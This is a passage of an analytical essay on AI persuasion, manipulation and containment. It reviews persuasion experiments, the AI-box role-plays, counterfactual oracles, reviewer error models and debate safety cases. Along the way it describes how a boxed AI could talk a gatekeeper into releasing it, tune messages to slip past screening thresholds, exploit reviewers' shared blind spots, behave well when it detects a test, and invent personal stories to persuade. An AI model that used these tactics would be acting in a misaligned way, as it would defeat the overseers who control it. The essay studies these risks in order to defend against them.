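The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

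Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. This fading would matter much more to an agent that wants a lasting change in what Ana believes than to one that needs her to grant one request this afternoon.

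### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied *manipulation*, defined as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each study concerned public policy, investment or health supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. Another talked to a model with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. A third read one-sided information cards instead.

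In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. The two models still influenced people's views about equally, and both influenced them more than the cards did. In the investment studies, the openly manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views but made no significant difference to how many people changed sides or staked real money.

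The results were different in the health studies. The manipulative model changed more people's preferences than either alternative. The model without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. The cards were unusually persuasive in these studies, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it had disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear mainly when people are already resisting it. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor way to estimate a model's influence, which could be large even if it used few of the tactics on the list.

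Akbulut and colleagues report most effects as odds ratios, which can make it hard to see how many people are affected. An odds ratio of 2 could mean that the share of people who do something rises from 20% to 33%, or only from 1% to 2%. For an agent that needs a few people out of many, even the smaller change could be valuable.

Every outcome in every domain also differed between at least two of the three countries, and India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or to spending money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons combined the experimental groups, so some of the variation may come from how people in each country respond to such studies in general, not from how AI affects them. Even so, a model fitted to people in the UK could mislead someone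 who used it in India.

### From the laboratory to the world

Two writers argued in autumn 2026 that these experiments make AI seem more influential than it is. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of a typical person and a typical professional. The experiments suggest a higher level, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world. Linch also thinks the donation experiment overstates its result, because people who give away part of a £1 bonus may behave differently with larger sums of their own money.

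Simon argues that persuading someone in a conversation is easier than getting her attention and overcoming her settled views. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. So even if a conversation with an AI costs almost nothing, a campaign saves only about a quarter to a half of its money.

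Hackenburg and colleagues mostly agree about these obstacles. They paid people for a quarter of an hour of attention, and the persuaders were strangers, whereas much real persuasion happens between people who know each other. They also note that mass persuasion usually depends more on how often people see a message than on how good it is.

Experiments may also understate AI's abilities. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Contractors hired by OpenAI rated its arguments at around the 78th percentile of human writers, while it reached about the 98th percentile when researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on the forum. The tests measured different things, so the gap may not be meaningful. But in the live test the model also invented personal histories, such as that of a rape victim, which an ethical experiment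 would not allow.

The secrecy also makes the lack of visible effects weaker evidence that AI persuasion is weak. Forum users didn't know they were arguing with an AI, and successful covert persuasion would often look like an ordinary change of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Nobody has published good measurements of how well these work, so the small apparent effect could mean that AI persuasion is weak outside the laboratory, that few people have used it seriously, or that observers have missed it.

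The obstacles also matter less for some targets than for others. Voters can ignore a political chatbot, but Ana's job is to answer requests, and someone employed to review an AI's work has to read what it writes. For these people, laboratory studies with paid, attentive participants may be a better guide than the results of election campaigns.

### What averages leave out

We can't tell from an average shift of 13 points how far an AI would move Ana, just as we couldn't with the message that persuaded one person in ten. Results for smaller groups help a little: the AI outperformed human persuaders by about 9 points among people who were fairly opposed to a proposal at the start, and by about 4 points among those who were fairly favourable, who had less room to move.

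Averages are even less informative about rare outcomes. Suppose a message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting someone to do something seriously harmful. In a trial with 1,000 people, there is a 37% chance that nobody does it, and a single case could be mistaken for chance. An agent that sent the message to 500 people would have a 39% chance of at least one success, assuming their responses were independent. Researchers also can't ethically try to cause serious harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, so trials will rarely measure the outcomes that overseers fear most.

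Drawing conclusions about far more capable agents is even harder. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, went with an extra 4 points of persuasion. Another tripling might add 4 more, but there is limited room to add claims unless the conversations get longer. The AI already wrote about 1,900 words in a 14-minute conversation, and three times as many would be about 5,700, which is more than most people could read in that time, let alone answer.

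Skill seems to have had a limited effect among the human persuaders. The elite debaters beat ordinary online workers by less than 4 points, and no individual human had an estimated effect above the AI's average. A persuader can achieve more in a short text conversation than this narrow range suggests, since the AI exceeded it by writing long, factual replies in under a second, which humans can't do. A more capable agent might find another such method, and we can't learn from experiments on current models whether one exists.

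An AI might have more influence over people if it had more time with them. In Dezfouli's trust game, the adversary had only ten rounds, and it gave up money in the early ones so that people would trust it with more later. In the persuasion experiments, the AI had a quarter of an hour with a stranger. Nobody has measured what an AI could do if it wrote to Ana every day for a year and could adjust after each reply.

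## What this means for containment

Nobody knows what an AI could do with a year of daily letters to Ana, but her overseers can refuse to let it write to her for that long. They can also shorten its messages, limit what it learns about her, or require a colleague's consent before she opens the archive. How strict these limits need to be depends partly on who can predict what she will do.

### Four cases

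We say someone can predict Ana if they accurately know P(Y | do(m)) for any message or script m they consider. The agent may or may not be able to do this, and the same is true of her overseers.

| Who can predict Ana | What the agent can plan | What the overseers can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | A whole conversation, rehearsed in private | Nothing that depends on how she reacts |
| Only the overseers | Approaches that work on most people, adjusted after each reply | Any script they have tested |
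| Both | A whole conversation, if it can get past the overseers' screening | Any script they have tested, if their model is right about it |
| Neither | Approaches that work on most people, adjusted after each reply | Nothing that depends on how she reacts |

If only the agent can predict Ana, the overseers have to rely on safeguards that work however she reacts. For example, if the archive needs two keys and Ana has only one, they know she can't open it alone, whatever she reads. When the overseers can predict her but the agent can't, the agent has to experiment on Ana herself, and each failed attempt may reveal what it is trying to do.

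If the agent and its overseers can both predict the human target, the agent can look for messages that only just pass the overseers' check. Suppose the overseers allow any message with at most a 1% chance of getting the agent into the archive. A hundred messages just under that limit would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if their effects were independent. The overseers therefore need a limit for the whole conversation, not just for each message. They also need a model of the target with no errors that the agent can find and exploit.

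If neither the agent nor its overseers can predict how the human target will respond, the agent still has the advantage. It can try something and see what happens, while the overseers can't promise anyone that the conversation is safe. This case is probably the closest to the present situation, since current models predict individuals poorly.

The risk of discovery might deter the agent. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of an alarm that ends its access for good, an agent that values its access as much as success won't try. But this protects Ana only if she raises the alarm, the overseers act on it, and the agent has something to lose.

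### Unpredictability as a defence

In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson apply their argument about chaos to manipulation. A superintelligence might emulate a person, try many prompts on the emulation, and send the real person whichever prompt worked best. They argue that this is impossible if chaos prevents the emulation. They also think something like an adversarial example for humans is less likely to exist if a person's precise response to a text is inherently unpredictable.

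A detailed simulation of a person probably would not predict her better than rules of thumb. For weather more than about ten days ahead, historical averages give better forecasts than detailed models of the atmosphere. Similarly, the best way to predict a person may be to imagine being in her place. Humans could have an advantage at this because their brains are built like the brain they are predicting.

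This argument is too strong as it stands. An emulation that mispredicts what Ana will do this afternoon could still give the right probabilities, which are all the agent needs to choose its best message. AI Impacts accepts that some of the brain's statistics may be predictable, and presents its page as a starting point for discussion rather than a list of conclusions. It suggests investigating how far the most effective human brainwashing has gone, but had not yet done so. The answer would give only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve.

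Chaos is a better objection to long plans than to short ones. AI Impacts describes a story it has heard but never found in writing, in which a boxed AI says something that slightly changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person she meets, starting a chain of events that ends in disaster. If such a plan had ten steps and each went as intended 90% of the time, the plan would work about 35% of the time. An agent that could see the result of each step could adjust the plan, but a contained agent may learn nothing after the first step. Overseers therefore have a reason to restrict what information reaches the agent as well as what it sends.

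Unpredictability also makes it harder to certify a conversation as safe. Suppose that without noise in her brain, Ana would always grant one request and always refuse another, but the noise reverses her decision one time in ten, whatever she reads. This hurts the agent only slightly, since its best message still works 90% of the time. It hurts the overseers far more, because even the safest message now has a 10% chance of opening the archive, so no message can keep the risk below 1%.

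Real noise probably matters mainly when a decision is close, so the overseers could still certify messages that leave Ana firmly against granting access. But an agent could also rely on a message that leaves her firmly in favour. Noise would be little protection against an agent that has found such a message, or against one that accepts a moderate chance of success.

### How much a text channel limits the agent

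Some sceptics think a text channel would limit the agent even if Ana were perfectly predictable. In their view, intelligence can't fully make up for too little information or too few possible actions. A superhuman chess program that could use only half its pieces might lose to a mediocre player, and an AI that can send only 500 words may be in a similar position. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe couldn't write ten words that would make him kill himself, because he thinks words don't have that kind of power.

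Caplan's claim limits what any ten-word message can do, which is the kind of result Ana's overseers want. Nobody could test every such message, so the claim depends on the belief that words affect people by giving them information and reasons, and that ten words can't hold enough of either to overcome the wish to live. That is very plausible, but it doesn't extend to Ana's archive, because her job is to grant requests and ten words are often enough to get one granted.

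The shortage of information about Ana may be a bigger obstacle than the shortage of words. Two computers can show identical pictures while running different operating systems, and an attack on one will generally fail on the other. An agent that has only Ana's letters is like an attacker who can see only the screen. However, an attacker could guess the operating system, because only a few are common. People also have a lot of psychology in common, and an AI trained on a huge amount of human writing has learned much of it before reading anything by Ana.

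Persuasion also often involves an exchange. An AI confined to a terminal can't offer money as an employer can, or company as a friend can, and Ana can always close her laptop. But it can offer answers, and people probably wouldn't go to the trouble of containing an AI unless they wanted them.

Believers in superhuman persuasion argue that although no politician, salesman or cult leader can win over everybody, most people may be susceptible to at least one of them, so an AI with all their skills would be more persuasive than any human. Sceptics reply that famous leaders also owed their influence to circumstances, including mass publicity and often a public that already wanted someone like them. Containment can at least keep an AI from reaching the public at large.

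Yudkowsky gives a different answer to people who are sure that nothing could persuade them. He says that if someone can't think of an argument that would change her mind, her brain has only searched and not found one yet. Ana's overseers faced the same problem when a million test messages all failed.

### The AI-box experiment

In March 2002, Yudkowsky tried to show this with a role-play in a private chat channel. He played an AI locked in a box, and Nathan Russell, who was sure he could keep it there, played the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he failed, but he persuaded Russell to let him out. In July he played David McFadzean for $20, and McFadzean also released him.

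The players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules for future games:

- The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting real friends or an imaginary committee.
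- The AI player decides the results of any tests in the story, such as whether its cure for cancer works.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out.
- Neither player reveals what they said, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky kept the winning argument secret because he didn't want people to read it and decide that it would never have worked on them. He has said only that he used no special trick and did it "the hard way". After people began to offer stakes of thousands of dollars, he played three more games. He won the first and lost the other two, for a total of three wins in five.

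Other people have played since, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a player called Datawitch describes feeling certain of winning, then giving in to a housemate after about four hours. The AI player in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who kept stalling to consult imaginary colleagues. That gatekeeper still gave the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones. The rules count this as a win for the gatekeeper, but in reality the containment would have failed.

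These results don't show how often people give in. Readers of Datawitch's account suspected that gatekeepers who win easily don't bother to report it. If gatekeepers lost 10% of games, and players reported every loss but only one win in ten, 53% of the reported games would be losses. Yudkowsky also chose his early opponents from people who proposed boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

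Without the transcripts, outsiders can't rule out that a gatekeeper accepted a bribe, or gave in to make the public take AI risk more seriously. One reader suggested letting a trusted third party read the logs and report only whether either had happened. One of the two players in Datawitch's game defended the secrecy. They had said many things they wouldn't want published, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. The transcripts that players have released seem to come mostly from games that the gatekeeper won.

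Every gatekeeper also knew that no dangerous AI would escape. One of Datawitch's readers compared the game with prisons, where inmates talk to guards every day and rarely get out. Another reader, who works in a hospital system, knew of several escapes but didn't say that any prisoner had talked a guard into helping. The prison comparison is reasonable evidence that human-level persuaders can be contained, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence can be, because nobody has guarded one.

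In other ways, the AI player has a harder task than a real superintelligence would. The player is only human, has a few hours instead of months, and can't win through a trick. So if the reports are true, they refute the claim that a determined person can always say no. But we can't tell from them whether a particular person would say no when the danger was real.

A real project would probably not leave the decision to release an AI to one person. Suppose each of three gatekeepers had an independent 20% chance of giving in. The AI would get out 49% of the time if any one of them could release it, but only 0.8% of the time if all three had to agree. Yudkowsky listed games with a committee among his ideas for future tests. Some believers in superhuman persuasion think a committee would hardly help, because to a superintelligence it is just several similar brains. If the same argument worked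 on all three, their chances would not be independent and 0.8% would be far too low, but requiring all three to agree would still stop an argument that worked on only one of them.

### Oracles with restricted answers

Other designs try to make an AI safe without estimating how persuadable people are. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which an oracle of unlimited intelligence has escape as its main goal, and at least one possible answer would get it released. They propose two ways to stop it from giving such an answer.

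A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. In the extreme case, it can say only yes or no. Ana's overseers used a perfect model to test the 20-bit codebook of such an oracle. Without that model, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. They would still need some idea of what could influence her, but a rough one may be enough if they set the limit well below that estimate.

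The oracle must care only about its reward for the current answer. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. Several oracles could do the same together. Suppose the overseers believe that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. If they can't check the first half before asking for the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both oracles are released when someone reads it.

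A short list of allowed answers makes the oracle much less useful. It can't give reasons, and people must find a way to judge its answer. If it recommends one of several research projects, for example, they could fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They must also avoid questions where giving an answer makes it true. If the oracle names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy it and push up the price.

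A *counterfactual oracle* avoids this problem and can give answers of any length. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design works like this:

1. The oracle writes a forecast o of some measurable quantity F.
2. With a small probability, an *erasure* E occurs. Nobody ever reads the forecast, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and people read the forecast afterwards.

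With I_E equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward can be written as

R = −I_E × (F − o)²

The oracle is rewarded only for forecasts that are erased before anyone reads them. These forecasts can't change F, so the oracle does best by reporting the average value it expects F to have if nobody reads its answer. An answer that persuaded someone to release the oracle would earn nothing, because people read answers only when the reward is zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same reasoning in a causal diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, and the reward comes only from the other, so the oracle has no incentive to influence its readers.

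Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have forecast 10.5, because publishing that number would have raised the profit to 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

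The counterfactual oracle is therefore often wrong about what actually happens. It would predict that 30% of archivists will grant the test request, but publishing that figure would lower the share to 22.5%. This is a good result when the prediction is meant as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the answers to help them prevent those risks.

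The main drawback of erasing answers is that it limits the questions people can ask. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, and the event must happen even if nobody reads the forecast. Doctors can ask whether a treatment works only if they are ready to test it after an erasure. People also can't put a question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased, because the first might then account for the effect of the second one's answer. And if the oracle learns only from erasures and these happen 1% of the time, it needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the oracle's internal planning, so users never lose an answer. But then there would be no real erasures to show whether the oracle was right about a world without readers.

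The design removes a reason to manipulate people, but it can't guarantee that they will react well to a true answer. It also assumes that the oracle pursues the reward its designers chose and can't tamper with the automatic system.

### Systems that don't model people

Containment would be easier if the agent knew little about human minds. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for more work on advanced AI that doesn't model people. They warned that a system with accurate models of people is similar in design to one that manipulates them, so a mistake in building the first could produce the second.

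Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a system's work is easier to check if the system doesn't know about people. Suppose an AI designs a transport network, and human experts approve the plan. If the AI knows about trains but not about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what impresses experts, it may have found a plan that looks better than it is. They compare the second case to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

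Avoiding models of people could make an AI much less useful. An AI that proves theorems might not need to know about people, but someone would still have to turn its theorems into something people want. It is hard even to state the task of designing a transport network without describing the passengers. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever made them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that training in computer-generated virtual worlds would produce fewer models of people than training on human text and video. Language models would be a poor starting point for such an AI because they learn mainly from human text.

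Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a less complete restriction. A *genie* is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie may model minds only in certain approved, simple ways, although it may understand machines and materials extremely well. To enforce this, its designers would need to detect every attempt to model a person or something that people partly affect. If the AI made one new attempt a second and a person had to approve each one, that person would have 86,400 to review every day.

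Arbital calls this a very severe restriction, but suggests that such an AI could still achieve important things. In a comment on the page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would accept such a loss of efficiency for safety. He also thought that if an AI was safe only until it began to think about people, something was deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble some other way. His second point is a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone. It is a weaker argument against using the restriction as one precaution among several, because an agent that can't predict Ana would find it harder to exploit her, whatever else was wrong with it. The agent could still harm her in ways that need no psychology, such as giving her plans for a machine that does something she doesn't expect.

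### Trying messages on simulated people

Overseers who have a model of Ana can try each message on a simulated Ana before the real one sees it. Even an imperfect model will catch some dangerous messages. But the simulated Ana has to be in the same situation as the real one.

Yudkowsky (2015) raised this problem in a discussion of AI that predicts people's answers instead of asking them. If the AI simulates a person answering a hundred questions, the simulated person reaches the last one having seen 99 questions that the real person hasn't, so the real person may behave differently. Ana's overseers could make the same mistake by simulating a long exchange and then sending her only the final letter. The simulated Ana may have refused because the earlier letters made her suspicious.

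The test also has to run long enough. A message may have no effect for a month and then change how Ana treats a request from someone else, so the overseers would have to simulate that month and the other people in it. If the agent will have a conversation with Ana, they also have to simulate the agent. If the simulated agent can tell that it is talking to a simulated Ana, it may behave well in the test even if the real agent would behave badly with the real Ana. This matters less for a single finished message, which stays the same whether or not the agent can detect the test.

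An accurate enough simulation might be able to suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant mention Bostrom's term *mind crime* for the mistreatment of such simulations. Overseers who tested a million cruel or frightening messages on a detailed emulation of Ana to protect the real Ana might be doing serious wrong. A simpler behavioural model would largely avoid this problem, but it would also be less likely to predict her response to an unusual message.

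### Current practice

In 2026, companies sell access to the leading AI systems to large numbers of people, and many of these systems can use the internet. Developers could choose to build restricted oracles or systems that don't model people, but that isn't their current practice. After losing the game, Datawitch similarly pointed out that OpenAI and Google had connected their AIs to the internet within months of launching them.

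One reader of that account suggested learning from fire safety. Cities assume fires will start, so they put walls and gaps between rooms, buildings and districts to keep a fire from spreading far. Overseers could take similar measures without a model of Ana. They could assume that someone will eventually let an AI out, divide up the computers it could run on, and regularly check that each machine is running only the software its owner ordered.

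Another reader pointed out that the gatekeeper's job still exists in a different form. Before a company releases a model, its employees read some of the model's text and decide whether the model is safe to approve.

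## What this means for human oversight

A model's targets include the employees who decide whether it is safe to release, because what they read affects whether they approve it. They also include the people whose judgements developers use in training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those they rated highly. This rewards any output that people rate highly, even if they do so because of their own mistakes.

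*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects several examples of people misjudging AI behavior. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using ratings from people who watched it on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and approved. In a later study, language models produced answers and programs that misled people who had too little time or skill to check them.

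The robot hand had no model of its raters. Suppose a company trains an AI to write reports on security incidents, and reviewers approve 60% of reports that honestly give the cause as unknown, but 75% of reports that confidently name a wrong cause. Training on approval will then favour the wrong reports, even if the AI has no model of the reviewers. Choosing between finished versions of the AI has a similar effect. If the company trains ten versions and releases the one with the best ratings, it may pick the one that misleads reviewers most often.

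### Random and systematic error

A reviewer's error can be random, such as a slip when she is tired, or systematic, such as a habit of trusting reports with many footnotes. Suppose reviewers rate reports from 0 to 10. Each rating differs from the report's true quality by a systematic error b, which all the reviewers share, plus an independent random error with standard deviation s. If n reviewers rate a report, the expected squared error of their average rating is

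b² + s²/n

With s = 2 and 100 reviewers, the random error in the average rating shrinks to about 0.2 points. But if footnotes add a point to every rating, the average is still a point too high. Training on many reports also averages out random errors, but the systematic error remains, so the model learns to add footnotes.

Majority votes have the same weakness. Suppose five reviewers each misjudge 20% of outputs. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are wrong about an output is

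10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

If they all misjudge the same outputs, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and four of the five reviewers add nothing.

Most groups of reviewers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose one output in ten contains a trap that fools all five reviewers, and they err independently on about 11% of the others, so that each still errs 20% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong about 11% of the time, and even a thousand reviewers would reduce this to just 10%. The error rate can be much higher if an agent has learned what the trap is, because it can put the trap in every bad output it wants approved, and the majority will approve them all.

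When a company chooses reviewers, it should therefore consider how much their errors overlap as well as how often each is wrong. Five experts who all err on the same 15% of outputs are worse as a group than five people who each err independently on 20%. The company can measure the overlap by planting known flaws and recording who misses which. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the flaws and their errors are independent, both will miss about 4%. If both miss the same 15%, they share most of their errors. This test can detect shared errors only on flaws that someone thought to plant. Copies of one AI model would probably share most of their errors, so adding them as reviewers would help little.

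Assigning reviewers at random also helps. Suppose half the reviewers are susceptible to flattery and the other half to technical jargon. An agent that knows who will read its report can use the right trick every time. If the company picks the reviewer at random after the agent submits the report, as in matching pennies, either trick alone works only half the time. If one reviewer from each group must approve, using only one of the tricks is not enough.

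A company can also choose at random which actions to review. Suppose it reviews 10% of an agent's actions and recognises 80% of the bad ones it reviews. It then has about a 98% chance of catching at least one bad action if the agent takes 50, but only an 8% chance if the agent takes just one. If all its reviewers have a blind spot for the kind of action the agent takes, they will catch none of the 50, however many they review.

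### Predicting approval and judging it

Even a perfect model of the company's reviewers, one that predicted every verdict, would not reveal which approvals were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. An observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation still cannot work out what she wants from that alone.

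Say Ana reviews reports too, and approves exactly those that sound confident. She may want accurate reports and wrongly take confidence as a sign of accuracy, or she may simply like confident reports. She may even want bad reports and be hopeless at picking them. All three explanations predict the same verdicts. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, her behaviour is

π = p(R)

where R is what she values and p is her *planner*, the process, including all its biases, that turns her values into behaviour. For any R whatsoever, there is a planner that produces the observed π. For example, it could ignore R and always produce π.

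Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify her values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. "She values doing exactly what she does" needs hardly any description beyond her behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account has to describe her values and her biases separately. An account in which her values are all reversed and she always chooses what she values least predicts the same behaviour as the realistic one, and is hardly any longer. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument holds only for languages that are reasonable in a sense nobody has made fully precise.

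To infer people's values from their behaviour, an observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which cannot be learned by observing behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. For instance, an observer could assume that people who review security reports want the reports to be accurate.

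The same gap affects the definition of manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates someone when it pushes her into situations where she acts badly by the standard of her own values. A perfect model of P(Y | do(m)) contains no such standard, so it can't distinguish a message that manipulates Ana from one that informs her. This hardly matters for the archive, because her overseers already know they don't want the agent in it. It matters much more when a reviewer's approval is the only available measure of whether an output is good.

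### Modelling what reviewers believe

Lang and Forré propose to correct reviewers' feedback by modelling what the reviewers believe they are seeing. If we know that a reviewer thought the robot hand had grasped the ball, we can infer from her approval that she likes grasping, and reward actual grasping from then on.

In their theory, a reviewer cares about certain *features* of an AI's behaviour. Her score depends on the features she believes are present, while the score the behaviour deserves depends on the features that really are:

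score given = Σ (believed strength of feature i) × (value of feature i)

score deserved = Σ (true strength of feature i) × (value of feature i)

In one example, a code reviewer scores four programs and misses a security hole in one of them. Because she never believes she is looking at a security hole, her scores contain no information about how much she minds security holes. A learning algorithm could conclude that she likes them, and this would fit all her feedback.

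The designers can solve this problem with a fifth program, which has a hole that she notices. Suppose she gives 10 points to working code in which she sees no hole and −40 to working code in which she sees one. She must then value a hole at −50. If the designers know that she missed the hole in the earlier program, they can correct its score from 10 to −40. So feedback from a reviewer who makes mistakes can still be enough to work out her values.

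Lang and Forré call a model of a reviewer's beliefs *complete* if her feedback determines how she would score any behaviour if she understood it. Their main sufficient condition is roughly that her beliefs about the examples she sees can be combined to cover every mixture of features that could occur. The method fails for a kind of harm that no reviewer ever recognises, because no score reflects it. An agent whose plans depend on facts its reviewers don't know could cause such harm.

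The designers need to know what was really in the program as well as what the reviewer believed. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and show that a richer model is enough if it is complete and can express everything the true one can. They suggest building such a model from large AI models, but call this proposal preliminary and do not test it. The resulting system would have information about both what is wrong with an output and whether the reviewer will notice. A system would need the same information to deceive her, which is close to the danger Kumar and Garrabrant described in AI that models people.

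### Debate before a simulated judge

Another proposal is to have a second AI point out what reviewers would miss. In *debate*, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a human judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what would have to be true for debate to make an AI safe. Most of the paper's contributors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

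The safety case is for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends out a paper that would have taken people one or two weeks. The company then resets the data centre. The safety case has to show that debate training makes all but a small fraction ε of the AI's answers correct, that continued training keeps ε small, and that so few errors can't cause a disaster.

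Training needs far more judgments than people can give, so the plan uses a *simulated judge*, an AI that predicts what a human judge would decide. This makes a model of the overseer part of the safety case. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out" in training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by arguments that exploit human biases or emotions. They set one limit on how far human judgments systematically depart from the truth and another on how far the simulation departs from the human judgments. If these limits are 3 and 2 percentage points, the simulated judge is off by at most 5 points.

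Developers could test the human judges in trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematical ones. But people might judge other subjects less well, and Buhl and colleagues don't know what level of systematic error would be low enough. The simulated judge's accuracy is also hard to measure, because training rewards the debaters for winning it over, so they may find arguments it judges wrongly even if it is accurate on ordinary ones. Buhl and colleagues also worry that the simulated judge might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, possibly in collusion with the AI in training. They suggest improving the human judgements with better tools, better-chosen judges, and rules that let debaters block types of claim that people tend to get wrong.

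A debater can also win with a false argument without exploiting any human weakness. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable amount of computing time. Buhl and colleagues hope that a new form of debate will make such arguments lose. So far, experiments have found that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, but have not found the same benefit when the debaters have little or no such advantage.

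Repeated checks have the same weakness as similar reviewers. Under the proposal, the company uses a paper only if it passes all of several debates. A false paper with an independent 50% chance of passing each debate has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten, but a false paper whose error the judge always overlooks passes all ten.

The safety case also pessimistically assumes that each remaining error is as harmful as a highly capable enemy could make it. Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions between training updates and at most 0.1% of them are bad. That allows ten bad actions, which may be tolerable if a disaster would take twenty, but not for Ana's archive, where one successful message is enough. Buhl and colleagues say that an AI that talks directly to the researchers would need a separate argument covering persuasion and blackmail, and that nobody can yet make a strong safety case from their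 sketch.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism of AI safety cases, which is that AI researchers have tended to treat them as justifications that developers write once the system exists. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Reviewers who followed this practice would keep measuring their own errors after release, since an agent may learn new ways to mislead them.

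### Reading the agent's own model of people

Models of reviewers are most likely to be wrong about the unusual outputs that a capable agent finds. The agent's own model of people might be more accurate for those outputs, so overseers could try to read that model instead. They have good reason to examine the agent's internals, because Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an agent believes its decisions are harmful.

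The best theoretical reason to expect that such a model exists is the earlier theorem from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). It shows that if an agent does well across many changed environments, a causal model of whatever affects its success can be recovered from its choices.

A small invented case shows how choices can reveal a belief. An agent forecasts whether Ana will grant a stranger's warm request, and gets a point if it is right. Experimenters tell it that, with probability q, they will override her and grant the request themselves. If the agent believes that she would otherwise grant it with probability r, the total probability of a yes is

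q + (1 − q) × r

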